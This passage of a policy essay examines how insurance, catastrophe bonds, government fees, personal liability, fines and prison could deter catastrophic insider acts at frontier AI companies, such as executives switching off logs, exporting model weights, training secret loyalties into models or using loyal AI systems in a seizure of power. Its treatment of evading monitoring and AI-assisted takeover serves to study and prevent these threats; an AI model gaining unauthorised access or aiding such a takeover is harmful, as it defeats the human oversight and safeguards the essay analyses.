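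Cover sold specifically for AI is far smaller. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers at most $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In October 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though people disputed the figure.

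AI companies also hold ordinary liability and cyber policies, many of which neither mention nor exclude AI. Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Journal that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk fell under such policies. An AI company might therefore have more cover than it appears to, but it might have to sue its insurer to find out whether a loss is covered.

Insurers have begun to close this gap with exclusions. Verisk, whose standard forms insurers use across the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of that year insurers had filed 2,369 of them for general liability policies across 49 states. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and few policies seem to contain one so far. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers that if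 they imposed AI exclusions, it would recommend that clients go elsewhere.

Older exclusions are a bigger obstacle to insuring catastrophic insider acts. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The standard American general liability form also excludes harm from insurrection, revolution and "usurped power". An insurer would have a good argument that this exclusion applies to a coup carried out with AI.

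Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 registration statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. Insurers' figures support this warning, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings. The filing also names insiders as a security threat, including people who might get a job at Anthropic under a false identity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

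### The American nuclear scheme

Nuclear power faced a similar shortage in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accident records to base prices on. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to the end of 2065.

Each large reactor site must carry $500 million of liability insurance. In January 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the requirement to this amount from $450 million. The insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk.

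If an accident costs more than $500 million, every operator in the country has to contribute. Under the limits set in 2023, an operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, or $166 million with a surcharge for legal costs and excess claims. With the surcharge, the roughly 95 reactors in the scheme would provide about $15.8 billion, and the site's own insurance brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Victims might wait for much of it, because an operator need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full $158 million would take more than six years.

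The operators owe nothing above the total. The Act provides that Congress will take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, but sets aside no money. Damages from a severe accident could easily exceed the total. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, not including the cost of decontamination and dismantling the reactors.

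The scheme protects victims of sabotage by an employee better than ordinary liability does. If the commission declares a serious release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up any defence based on lack of fault, including the argument that a third person's unforeseeable act caused the harm. Victims would therefore not have to show that the saboteur was acting in the course of his job, the point on which the claim against Morrisons failed.

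The pooled payments are an existing example of rivals sharing liability, though each operator owes the same amount per reactor however safely it runs its plants. If six AI companies had to fund a scheme of the same size, each would owe about $2.6 billion after an accident. Anthropic could pay this with 2 per cent of the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. The sum is affordable mainly because it is small compared with the harm a catastrophic act could cause.

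### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout would require only the few frontier AI companies to carry insurance, and only against named catastrophes. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could gain from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research.

Under his plan, each company would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer rated highly for financial strength. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A company could not use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers and serving no one else. Otherwise the richest developers would in effect insure themselves, much as the coal companies did with self-bonds. OpenAI was already considering a form of self-insurance from its investors' money in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic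 could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*.

Trout contrasts this with a broad law requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst risks where they could, and spend little on studying the rest.

He expects ordinary insurers to refuse his narrower version at first. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that cover would be unavailable much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, it would threaten to make insurance companies pool their money, as nuclear insurers do.

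A mutual would return any surplus to the developers, so they would all gain from preventing losses. It could pay for safety research that no single company wants to fund for its rivals' benefit. Trout also suggests that developers lend it their engineers. This would give it expertise, but an engineer who inspected several companies' defences would become an insider at all of them. To reduce the danger of theft, the mutual would do better to hire permanent inspectors and restrict what each can see.

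For a company as rich as Anthropic, the main weakness of the plan is that the insurer pays first. Without insurance, the company would bear an entire $2 billion loss itself, so it would already have reason to spend up to $16 million a year on the controls in the earlier example. Insurance removes that reason, though an insurer that monitors well restores it. Insurance therefore improves on having none only if the insurer knows something the company does not, or cares about something the company neglects.

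Trout accepts that insurance would do little to make up for the largest developers' limited wealth. He expects it to help because competition for customers and founders' optimism lead companies to neglect rare disasters. A premium of $100 million every year is harder to ignore than a small chance of a huge loss. That is plausible, but it means his plan would correct poor judgement more than it would solve the problem of developers being judgment-proof. For a small developer with $200 million, the same cover would help with both problems.

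Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed making developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a cap, and making them the only parties victims could sue. He doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. At the time, few AI start-ups could have paid anything close to that. Investors have since valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a $200 billion cap could now shield a company that has more than that to lose.

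Making the developer the only defendant would also stop victims from suing the insider. International nuclear conventions have a similar rule, but they let the operator recover its payments from an individual who intended to cause the damage. An AI law would need the same exception, or it would remove the insider's liability to victims altogether.

### Whether insurers are good monitors

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually make their customers safer. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), as Trout summarises it, they point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. If an insurer pays for safety research, a competitor may also use the results to undercut it.

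Trout replies that a single mutual has no competitors to undercut it. This deals with the pricing problem but may worsen the concealment problem. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge a company by the standards of its industry. Trout notes that an insurer covering the whole industry might then prefer to keep those standards low, because a higher standard would expose all its customers to more claims. He therefore favours strict liability, under which the insurer saves money only if there is less harm.

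Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more direct warning from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they argue that insurers will struggle to compare how dangerous different AI companies' technologies are. Schwarcz and Wolff expect premiums to depend on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves.

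Trout answers by citing the finances of cyber insurance. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4 per cent of what they collected in premiums. These figures show that insurers charged enough in total but, as Trout acknowledges, not that they charged careless customers more. A company has no reason to improve its controls if doing so doesn't change its premium. A premium based on size might lead a company to deploy AI less widely, but would not lead it to watch its engineers.

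Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a certain control. Cyber insurers have required customers to use multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. An AI insurer could require two people to approve any export of model weights, without calculating exactly how much this reduces the risk. Such conditions are probably more useful against insider threats than finely adjusted premiums.

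The best evidence for Trout's position comes from nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and adjusts its premium, and its ratings correlate with the safety records kept by both the government regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor core damage about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

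It is unclear how much of this would carry over to AI. America's dozens of reactors changed slowly, and inspectors could apply much of what they learned at one to the next. But a frontier AI company may replace its best model within months. Even in the nuclear industry, American Nuclear Insurers has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, adjusted for inflation, so it has never taken on the cost of a catastrophic accident.

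Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. An AI insurer that thought only about engineers selling model weights might overlook an executive who trains a secret loyalty into a model. But researchers have already described that danger in detail, so an insurer could look for it.

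Trout describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after a utility ignored its warnings, sent them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. An AI mutual could have even more influence if developers needed its cover to operate legally. It could tell a board that cover would end unless the chief executive restored the logs he had switched off. This would give directors a commercial reason to confront him, although the threat depends on the government being willing to close an uninsured company.

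### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could get cover from investors instead of an insurer, through a catastrophe bond. The bond pays investors a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI.

A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, so victims would not have to collect it from a bankrupt developer. In this respect the scheme resembles a cash deposit more than a promise to pay. The proposal assumes that disasters would cost investors an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. To attract investors to a risk that nobody can estimate well, it adds four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. Five developers paying $10 million each a year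 could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests that the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Each developer's payments would depend on an independent safety index. If the index covered controls on staff, a company that let one executive switch off its logs would pay more. But as with an insurer's prices, the difficulty is that someone has to measure how safe each company is, and investors may know even less about a company's staff than a specialised insurer would.

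Investors would also need a clear rule for when they lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would release the money sooner, but an insider might not trigger it. For example, an executive using his own company's models with his own password would already have all the access he needed. The proposal would combine the two rules, with a measurable event freezing the money until a court decided who was liable.

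Hurricanes do not usually cause the stock market to fall, which is one reason investors like bonds that cover hurricane losses. An AI catastrophe probably would, so investors in bonds covering one would want higher interest or would bet against AI shares to protect themselves. An insider could also bet against AI shares before leaking a model, and his profit would raise G. But he could already do this with any listed AI company's shares, so the bonds would add little to the temptation.

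The next table compares the amounts of cover with a $1 trillion loss.

| Source of cover | Amount | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | $50 million | 0.005 per cent |
| OpenAI's reported AI cover in 2025 (disputed) | $300 million | 0.03 per cent |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, as proposed | $350 million to $500 million | 0.035 to 0.05 per cent |
| Trout's minimum for each developer | $2 billion | 0.2 per cent |
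| American nuclear scheme, all operators together | $16.3 billion | 1.6 per cent |
| Trout's estimate of the most any company could buy | $20 billion | 2 per cent |

Adding $20 billion to Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would raise the share that victims could collect only slightly, from 13 to 15 per cent.

### The state as last insurer

Only a government could cover most of the remaining loss, and some people in the industry have asked the US government to do so. A free guarantee would make developers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the cost of the worst outcomes. Trout instead wants the government to charge each developer a fee that reflects its risk, which would in effect be a tax on the danger the developer creates.

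If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, full government cover would cost it $1 billion a year. If the developer had $130 billion of its own, the government could keep that money at risk by covering only the remaining losses of about $870 billion, for a fee of $870 million a year. Better controls on insiders that halved the chance of a catastrophe would then save the developer $435 million a year and reduce the risk to its own assets.

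The fee would avoid two of the main weaknesses of damages. It would not be limited by what the company had left after a catastrophe, and the government would collect it before any insider could take over the courts. The fee could also work without compensating victims. For example, charging companies for the risk of a coup could lead them to improve their controls, even though a government installed by that coup would probably not compensate anyone.

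But the government would have to estimate the risk. If its estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the fee for full cover could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. The government could survey experts, including the developers' own staff, or use prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, but Trout says these methods still need considerable work. Developers would lobby for a low figure, and nobody could use past catastrophes to show that it was too low.

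A founder who owned 1 per cent of the company would bear only $10 million of a $1 billion fee, and he would bear it whether or not he went ahead with a catastrophic act. The fee could help only by making the board and the other shareholders willing to pay for controls that he could not switch off.

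## Personal liability for managers and helpers

A founder may care little about a fee charged to his company, but he can rarely carry out a catastrophic act alone. He needs someone to switch off the logs or approve the export of the weights, and directors who don't ask about it. If these people risked their own money, some might refuse to go along. Most own far less than the founder, but a smaller penalty could deter them because they also have far less to gain.

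### What a helper can gain and lose

Suppose a leader who expects to gain $10 billion offers an engineer $5 million to disable the monitoring of a training run. The engineer has an 80 per cent chance of losing the $10 million that creditors could take from him. His expected loss of $8 million exceeds the payment, so he refuses, even if the act would cause $1 trillion of harm. A penalty has to match the harm to produce the right level of care, but it only has to exceed the person's gain to deter a deliberate act.

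Victims can generally sue a knowing helper for the whole loss. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a burglar had killed a doctor who surprised him while he was burgling the doctor's house. The burglar's live-in partner had kept the books for his trade in stolen goods. A federal appeals court held her liable for more than $5 million for the death, although she had not known of any plan to hurt anyone. The US Supreme Court stressed in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that a helper must take part consciously and culpably to be liable. An engineer who disables a log because he thinks it is routine maintenance would not be liable on this basis.

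The engineer's $8 million expected loss assumes that the attempt fails or that the courts survive it. Suppose instead that the leader would pay him only after success, and that success would put both of them beyond the courts' reach. He then helps if s × $5 million exceeds (1 − s) × $8 million, where s is his estimate of the chance of success, so he must think the attempt has at least a 62 per cent chance of succeeding.

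However, the leader decides how much to offer. At a 20 per cent chance of success, he could recruit the engineer for $32 million, or 0.32 per cent of the $10 billion. The next table gives the share he would have to promise if he needed several such helpers.

| Chance of success | 3 helpers | 10 helpers | 100 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 24 per cent | 79 per cent | 792 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 152 per cent |
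| 20 per cent | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 8 per cent |

Damages against helpers can make a plan unaffordable if it needs 100 people and is unlikely to succeed, but they hardly affect a plan that needs three people and has an even chance of success. If AI systems can do the work of most of the helpers, more attempts will be of the second kind, and courts cannot collect damages from an AI system that has no money.

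These figures hold only if the helpers trust the leader to pay. No court would enforce a promise of money for overthrowing the government, and a leader with a loyal AI workforce would have little further use for his human helpers. If they think there is only a one in four chance he will keep his word, he has to promise four times as much. But he needs to promise much less to people who believe in his cause.

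Helpers can also report the plan. If each person the leader approaches has a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, he has a 35 per cent chance of approaching ten people without being reported. If fear of liability raises each person's chance of reporting to 20 per cent, his chance falls to 11 per cent. If he approaches only three people, the same increase lowers his chance from 73 to 51 per cent.

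A company could encourage reports by promising to drop its own claims against the first helper who comes forward, much as American competition authorities spare the first cartel member to confess. The promise would not bind victims or prosecutors, but it would give each helper a reason to worry that another might report first.

### Directors and officers who fail to look

Careless directors and supervisors can also make a catastrophe possible. They gain nothing from the act, so even a small penalty might make them ask more questions. But American law seldom imposes one. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, write that directors and officers are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they were directly involved or completely neglected their supervisory duties.

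Delaware's courts have developed most of the law on this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge accepted that directors have a duty to oversee the company, but called a claim for breaching it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) explains that claimants must show that directors "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. Directors who review insider security once a year, even badly, would probably not be liable.

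*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, was responsible for a "safe and respectful workplace", according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored warnings about sexual harassment. The judge held that they had stated a valid claim, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. According to JD Supra, he dismissed the claims against the company's directors five weeks later because the shareholders had not alleged enough facts to suggest bad faith.

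An officer's duty generally covers his own area and includes reporting serious warnings to his superiors or the board. The head of security at an AI company could therefore breach this duty by deliberately keeping quiet after learning that the chief executive had switched off the logs.

Delaware's courts have been more willing to allow oversight claims about risks at the centre of a company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors of an ice-cream maker had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. Petrin thinks this line of cases could help claimants at companies whose core business is AI, but notes that courts have not yet tested Delaware's oversight rules on AI.

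The best case against an AI company's directors would probably rest on promises they had ignored. California already requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders. A board that approved such a framework and never asked whether anyone followed it would find it hard to plead ignorance. Petrin similarly argues that harms that have already led to lawsuits put managers on notice, whereas a kind of harm that has never happened is much harder to foresee.

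Shareholders usually bring oversight claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company rather than to the strangers it harmed.

### Waivers, indemnities and insurance

Since 1986, Delaware has let a company's charter, its founding document, waive directors' liability to the company and its shareholders for careless decisions. In August 2022, it extended this to certain senior officers (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022, *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation*). The waiver for officers is narrower because it does not cover claims by the company itself or by shareholders on its behalf, which is the form most oversight claims take (Cal Corporate Law, *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?*).

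A Delaware corporation's charter cannot waive an officer's liability for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit, according to Hunton's *A Quick Guide to Officer Exculpation Under Delaware Law*. A manager who knowingly helps with a theft or a coup would fall into several of these categories. A waiver also has no effect on claims by third parties.

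Delaware also lets a company cover a manager's legal fees, damages and settlements in a lawsuit brought by a third party if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving the company, or at least not working against it. If the company is suing him, it can usually cover only his legal fees. It may also pay those fees during the case in return for a promise to repay them if he turns out not to qualify, but it will recover little if he has spent or lost everything by then.

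California goes further for ordinary employees. Section 2802 of its Labor Code requires an employer to cover losses that an employee suffers by obeying its directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. If a chief executive tells an engineer to remove a safeguard and says the lawyers have approved it, and the engineer believes him, the engineer may owe victims money, but the company has to reimburse him. This is fair to the engineer, but it gives him no financial reason to check whether the order is lawful.

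Companies normally buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers managers when the company cannot pay for them or is not allowed to. Policies exclude deliberate fraud, criminal acts and illegal profits, but the exclusion typically applies only after a final judgment that can no longer be appealed. Until then the insurer pays for lawyers, and if the parties settle, there may never be a judgment. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for ignoring safety, and insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves.

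| Protection | Careless manager | Manager who helps on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| High bar for oversight claims | Usually protects him | No protection |
| Charter waiver | Directors, and some officers in some suits | No protection |
| Indemnity from the company | Usually available | Not for damages, though the company may advance legal fees |
| Employee indemnity in California | The company must pay | None if he believed the order was unlawful |
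| Directors' and officers' insurance | Usually pays | Usually pays until a final judgment, and so may pay for a settlement |

Someone who knowingly helps can therefore lose most of what he owns if his knowledge is proved, while a careless manager risks almost nothing. This gives a manager with suspicions a reason not to investigate them, because what he learns could expose him to the same losses as a knowing helper.

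Most exclusions apply separately to each person, so an insurer can refuse to pay for a guilty director and still cover an innocent one. But directors usually decide whether the company indemnifies its managers. If the chief executive controls the board, he can offer his helpers generous legal funding, and perhaps nobody will challenge it until a new board or a bankruptcy trustee takes over.

### Evidence from bankers

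*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses a change in marital property law to test whether managers take more risk when they have less to lose. It studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. When a national bank failed, its shareholders had to contribute up to the face value of their shares. Managers were often shareholders, so they could owe money personally. Under the older law, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the change.

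Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts at stake because one married before the law and the other after it. If each had $20,000 of his own and a wife with $20,000, creditors could take $40,000 from the first but only $20,000 from the second.

Some bankers had less personal liability because they married after a change in the law. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it more likely that liability was the cause. But bankers choose when to marry, so those who married before and after the change might have differed in other ways. Koudijs and his colleagues found no evidence that the reduced liability led to more investment.

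The study supports Shavell's prediction that people with more collectible wealth take more care, and it is one of the few to compare different levels of that wealth rather than different chances of being caught. But a country bank's losses were roughly as large as its managers' fortunes, and most of the risks were ordinary commercial ones. The study is therefore better evidence that personal liability would make an AI company's managers enforce routine security rules than that it would deter someone planning to seize power.

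Britain tried a modern version after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of his responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in his area, regulators can punish him if they show that he did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank is not allowed to pay his fine.

The fines have been few and modest. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer at TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. TSB had paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

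When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. This is much weaker evidence than the New England study, because the firms were answering their own regulator and nobody compared them with similar firms outside the regime. In July 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden.

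Written statements of each executive's responsibilities may be the most useful part for an AI company. If one named executive is responsible for the logs and another for exports of weights, neither can say afterwards that he thought the other was checking. A company could require such statements by contract and withhold part of an executive's deferred pay if he failed to take reasonable steps.

### Over-caution, recruitment and concealment

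Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, warn that courts can misjudge an employee's behaviour. An employee who fears this may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile work. Suppose a manager with $10 million has to approve a security update that would save the company $5 million. If he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a court would later blame him for a disaster and take all his money, approving the update costs him $100,000 on average, so he is better off delaying unless he shares in the $5 million.

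Personal liability could also attract managers with little to lose, whom it deters least. If a job carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything, someone with $10 million needs about $100,000 more in annual pay to accept it, while someone with $500,000 needs only $5,000. Experienced directors with savings might stay away. Delaware introduced its charter waivers partly because insurance had become scarce and companies feared that they could not recruit directors.

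A manager who may have made a mistake also has a reason to hide it. If a supervisor finds that weights leaked after he approved an export, reporting it promptly might let the company stop them from spreading, but would also produce the main evidence against him. Heavy penalties on the company can strengthen his reason to stay silent, because they also put his colleagues' shares and jobs at risk. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on professional firms may discourage monitoring for misconduct within them.

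Polinsky and Shavell would hold the company strictly liable but punish employees only for negligence. The company then bears the cost of every accident, while an employee who takes proper care pays nothing. This reduces over-caution if courts judge care accurately. A rule for AI companies could also count prompt reporting as part of proper care, so that a manager who reported his own mistake would lose less than one who hid it.

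They would also let companies indemnify employees, or let employees buy insurance, provided that the employee and the company together are liable for the full harm. The company would then weigh the employee's peace of mind against the extra accidents. In a catastrophe, the two together cannot pay for the full harm, so the condition fails and the company would ignore the part that falls on strangers.

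### Fines and imprisonment

Polinsky and Shavell mainly argue that the state can take more from an employee than his employer can. In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can reduce its probability from 4 to 1 per cent by taking $2,000 worth of care, which saves $15,000 of expected harm. The worst his employer can do is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Carelessness therefore costs him about $970 in expected pay and saves him $2,000, so he is careless.

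Now the state adds a fine of $100,000, which the employee can pay but his employer could not have collected. Carelessness then costs him about $4,000 on average, so he takes care. The total cost of his work, including the expected harm, falls from $50,000 to $37,000 if the company's liability drops by the amount of the fine. The company is better off, although it has to pay him slightly more to accept the risk.

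Polinsky and Shavell think a fine can collect more money than damages because the state can threaten to jail people who do not pay. This threat gives them a strong incentive to reveal hidden money or borrow from relatives. In the United States, the threat works only against people who could pay, because *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983) generally prevents courts from jailing someone for being too poor to pay.

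Prison can deter people when the threat of losing everything they own is not enough. If the engineer has an 80 per cent chance of losing his $10 million, his expected loss is $8 million, and he would accept the leader's offer of $20 million. If the same 80 per cent chance also carries a long prison sentence, which he would give up $30 million to avoid, his expected loss rises to $32 million and he refuses.

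Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that the main economic reason for criminal punishment is that the money penalty needed for deterrence can exceed what the offender owns. This is most likely when he has few assets, would probably escape punishment or stands to gain a lot. The state should still take his money first, because a fine costs society less than a prison term that deters equally well. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) similarly describe prison as a second-best choice for environmental offences when limited assets or legal caps on fines leave too little incentive to comply.

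Prison is costly because the state has to run it and loses the prisoner's work. In *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1987) found that if courts were perfectly informed, the state would never have to use such punishments, because the threat would stop everyone it could deter. Real courts make mistakes, so some people go to prison. The expense is a weak objection to imprisoning someone for a catastrophic insider act, because a year in an American federal prison costs the government roughly $44,000 and the harm could be millions of times larger.

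Shavell's 1985 article also questions why criminal law punishes failed attempts less than completed crimes, and finds that doing so has no advantage for deterrence. This matters for a seizure of power because courts may be able to punish only the attempts that fail. A light sentence for an engineer caught before he had exported any weights would weaken the one threat that could have deterred him.

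### Professional bans

A ban from the industry costs a helper his future earnings there, as a ruined reputation would, and keeps him away from other companies' models. Shavell's *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* points out that imprisoning an offender can prevent harm however low the chance of catching him is, whereas deterrence may need a fairly high chance. A ban works in a similar way to prison if employers obey it.

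Bans are easiest to enforce where people need permission to work. British regulators must approve a bank's senior managers, so they can keep someone out of those jobs. American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies. AI engineers need no licence. A company can dismiss an engineer and refuse to rehire him, but California generally voids contracts that stop former employees from working for a competitor.

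A ban would be most useful after a small offence, before the offender had access to anything that could cause a catastrophe. It would not stop a person who already had a copy of the weights, or who went to work in a country that ignored the ban.

### Criminal liability for AI companies

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence in response to the Hugging Face attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above some threshold. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

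Slabe based the proposal on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. He credits Mihailis Diamantis with the alternative of treating an AI system as the company's employee, so that its conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards, and that courts would still have to find a guilty state of mind somewhere.

Slabe's offence would cover some insider acts better than others. If an engineer used his employer's AI agents to attack a hospital, the company would have to show that its controls on staff were reasonable. If he instead sold the model's weights to a gang that ran them on its own computers, the company might escape liability, because it developed the system but did not deploy it for that purpose. A fine, like damages, is limited by what the company can pay. A court could do more by ordering the company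 to withdraw a model or rebuild its controls under supervision.

The proposal targets companies rather than their managers, but the US Supreme Court has upheld convictions of individual officers for what their staff did. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. He was fined $250. Slabe also cites Australian workplace manslaughter laws, under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death.

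Under *Park*, an officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. A head of security might use it if the chief executive had overruled him. Also telling the board would strengthen his defence, which would give him a reason to make a report that might stop the act.

The state imposes all of these punishments and can also withdraw them. A president can undo a federal sentence, as Levandowski's pardon showed. In January 2025, President Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people over the attack on the US Capitol four years earlier, including men serving long terms for seditious conspiracy. A helper who expects his side to win eventually, even if the first attempt fails, may discount a 20-year sentence almost as heavily as a lawsuit.
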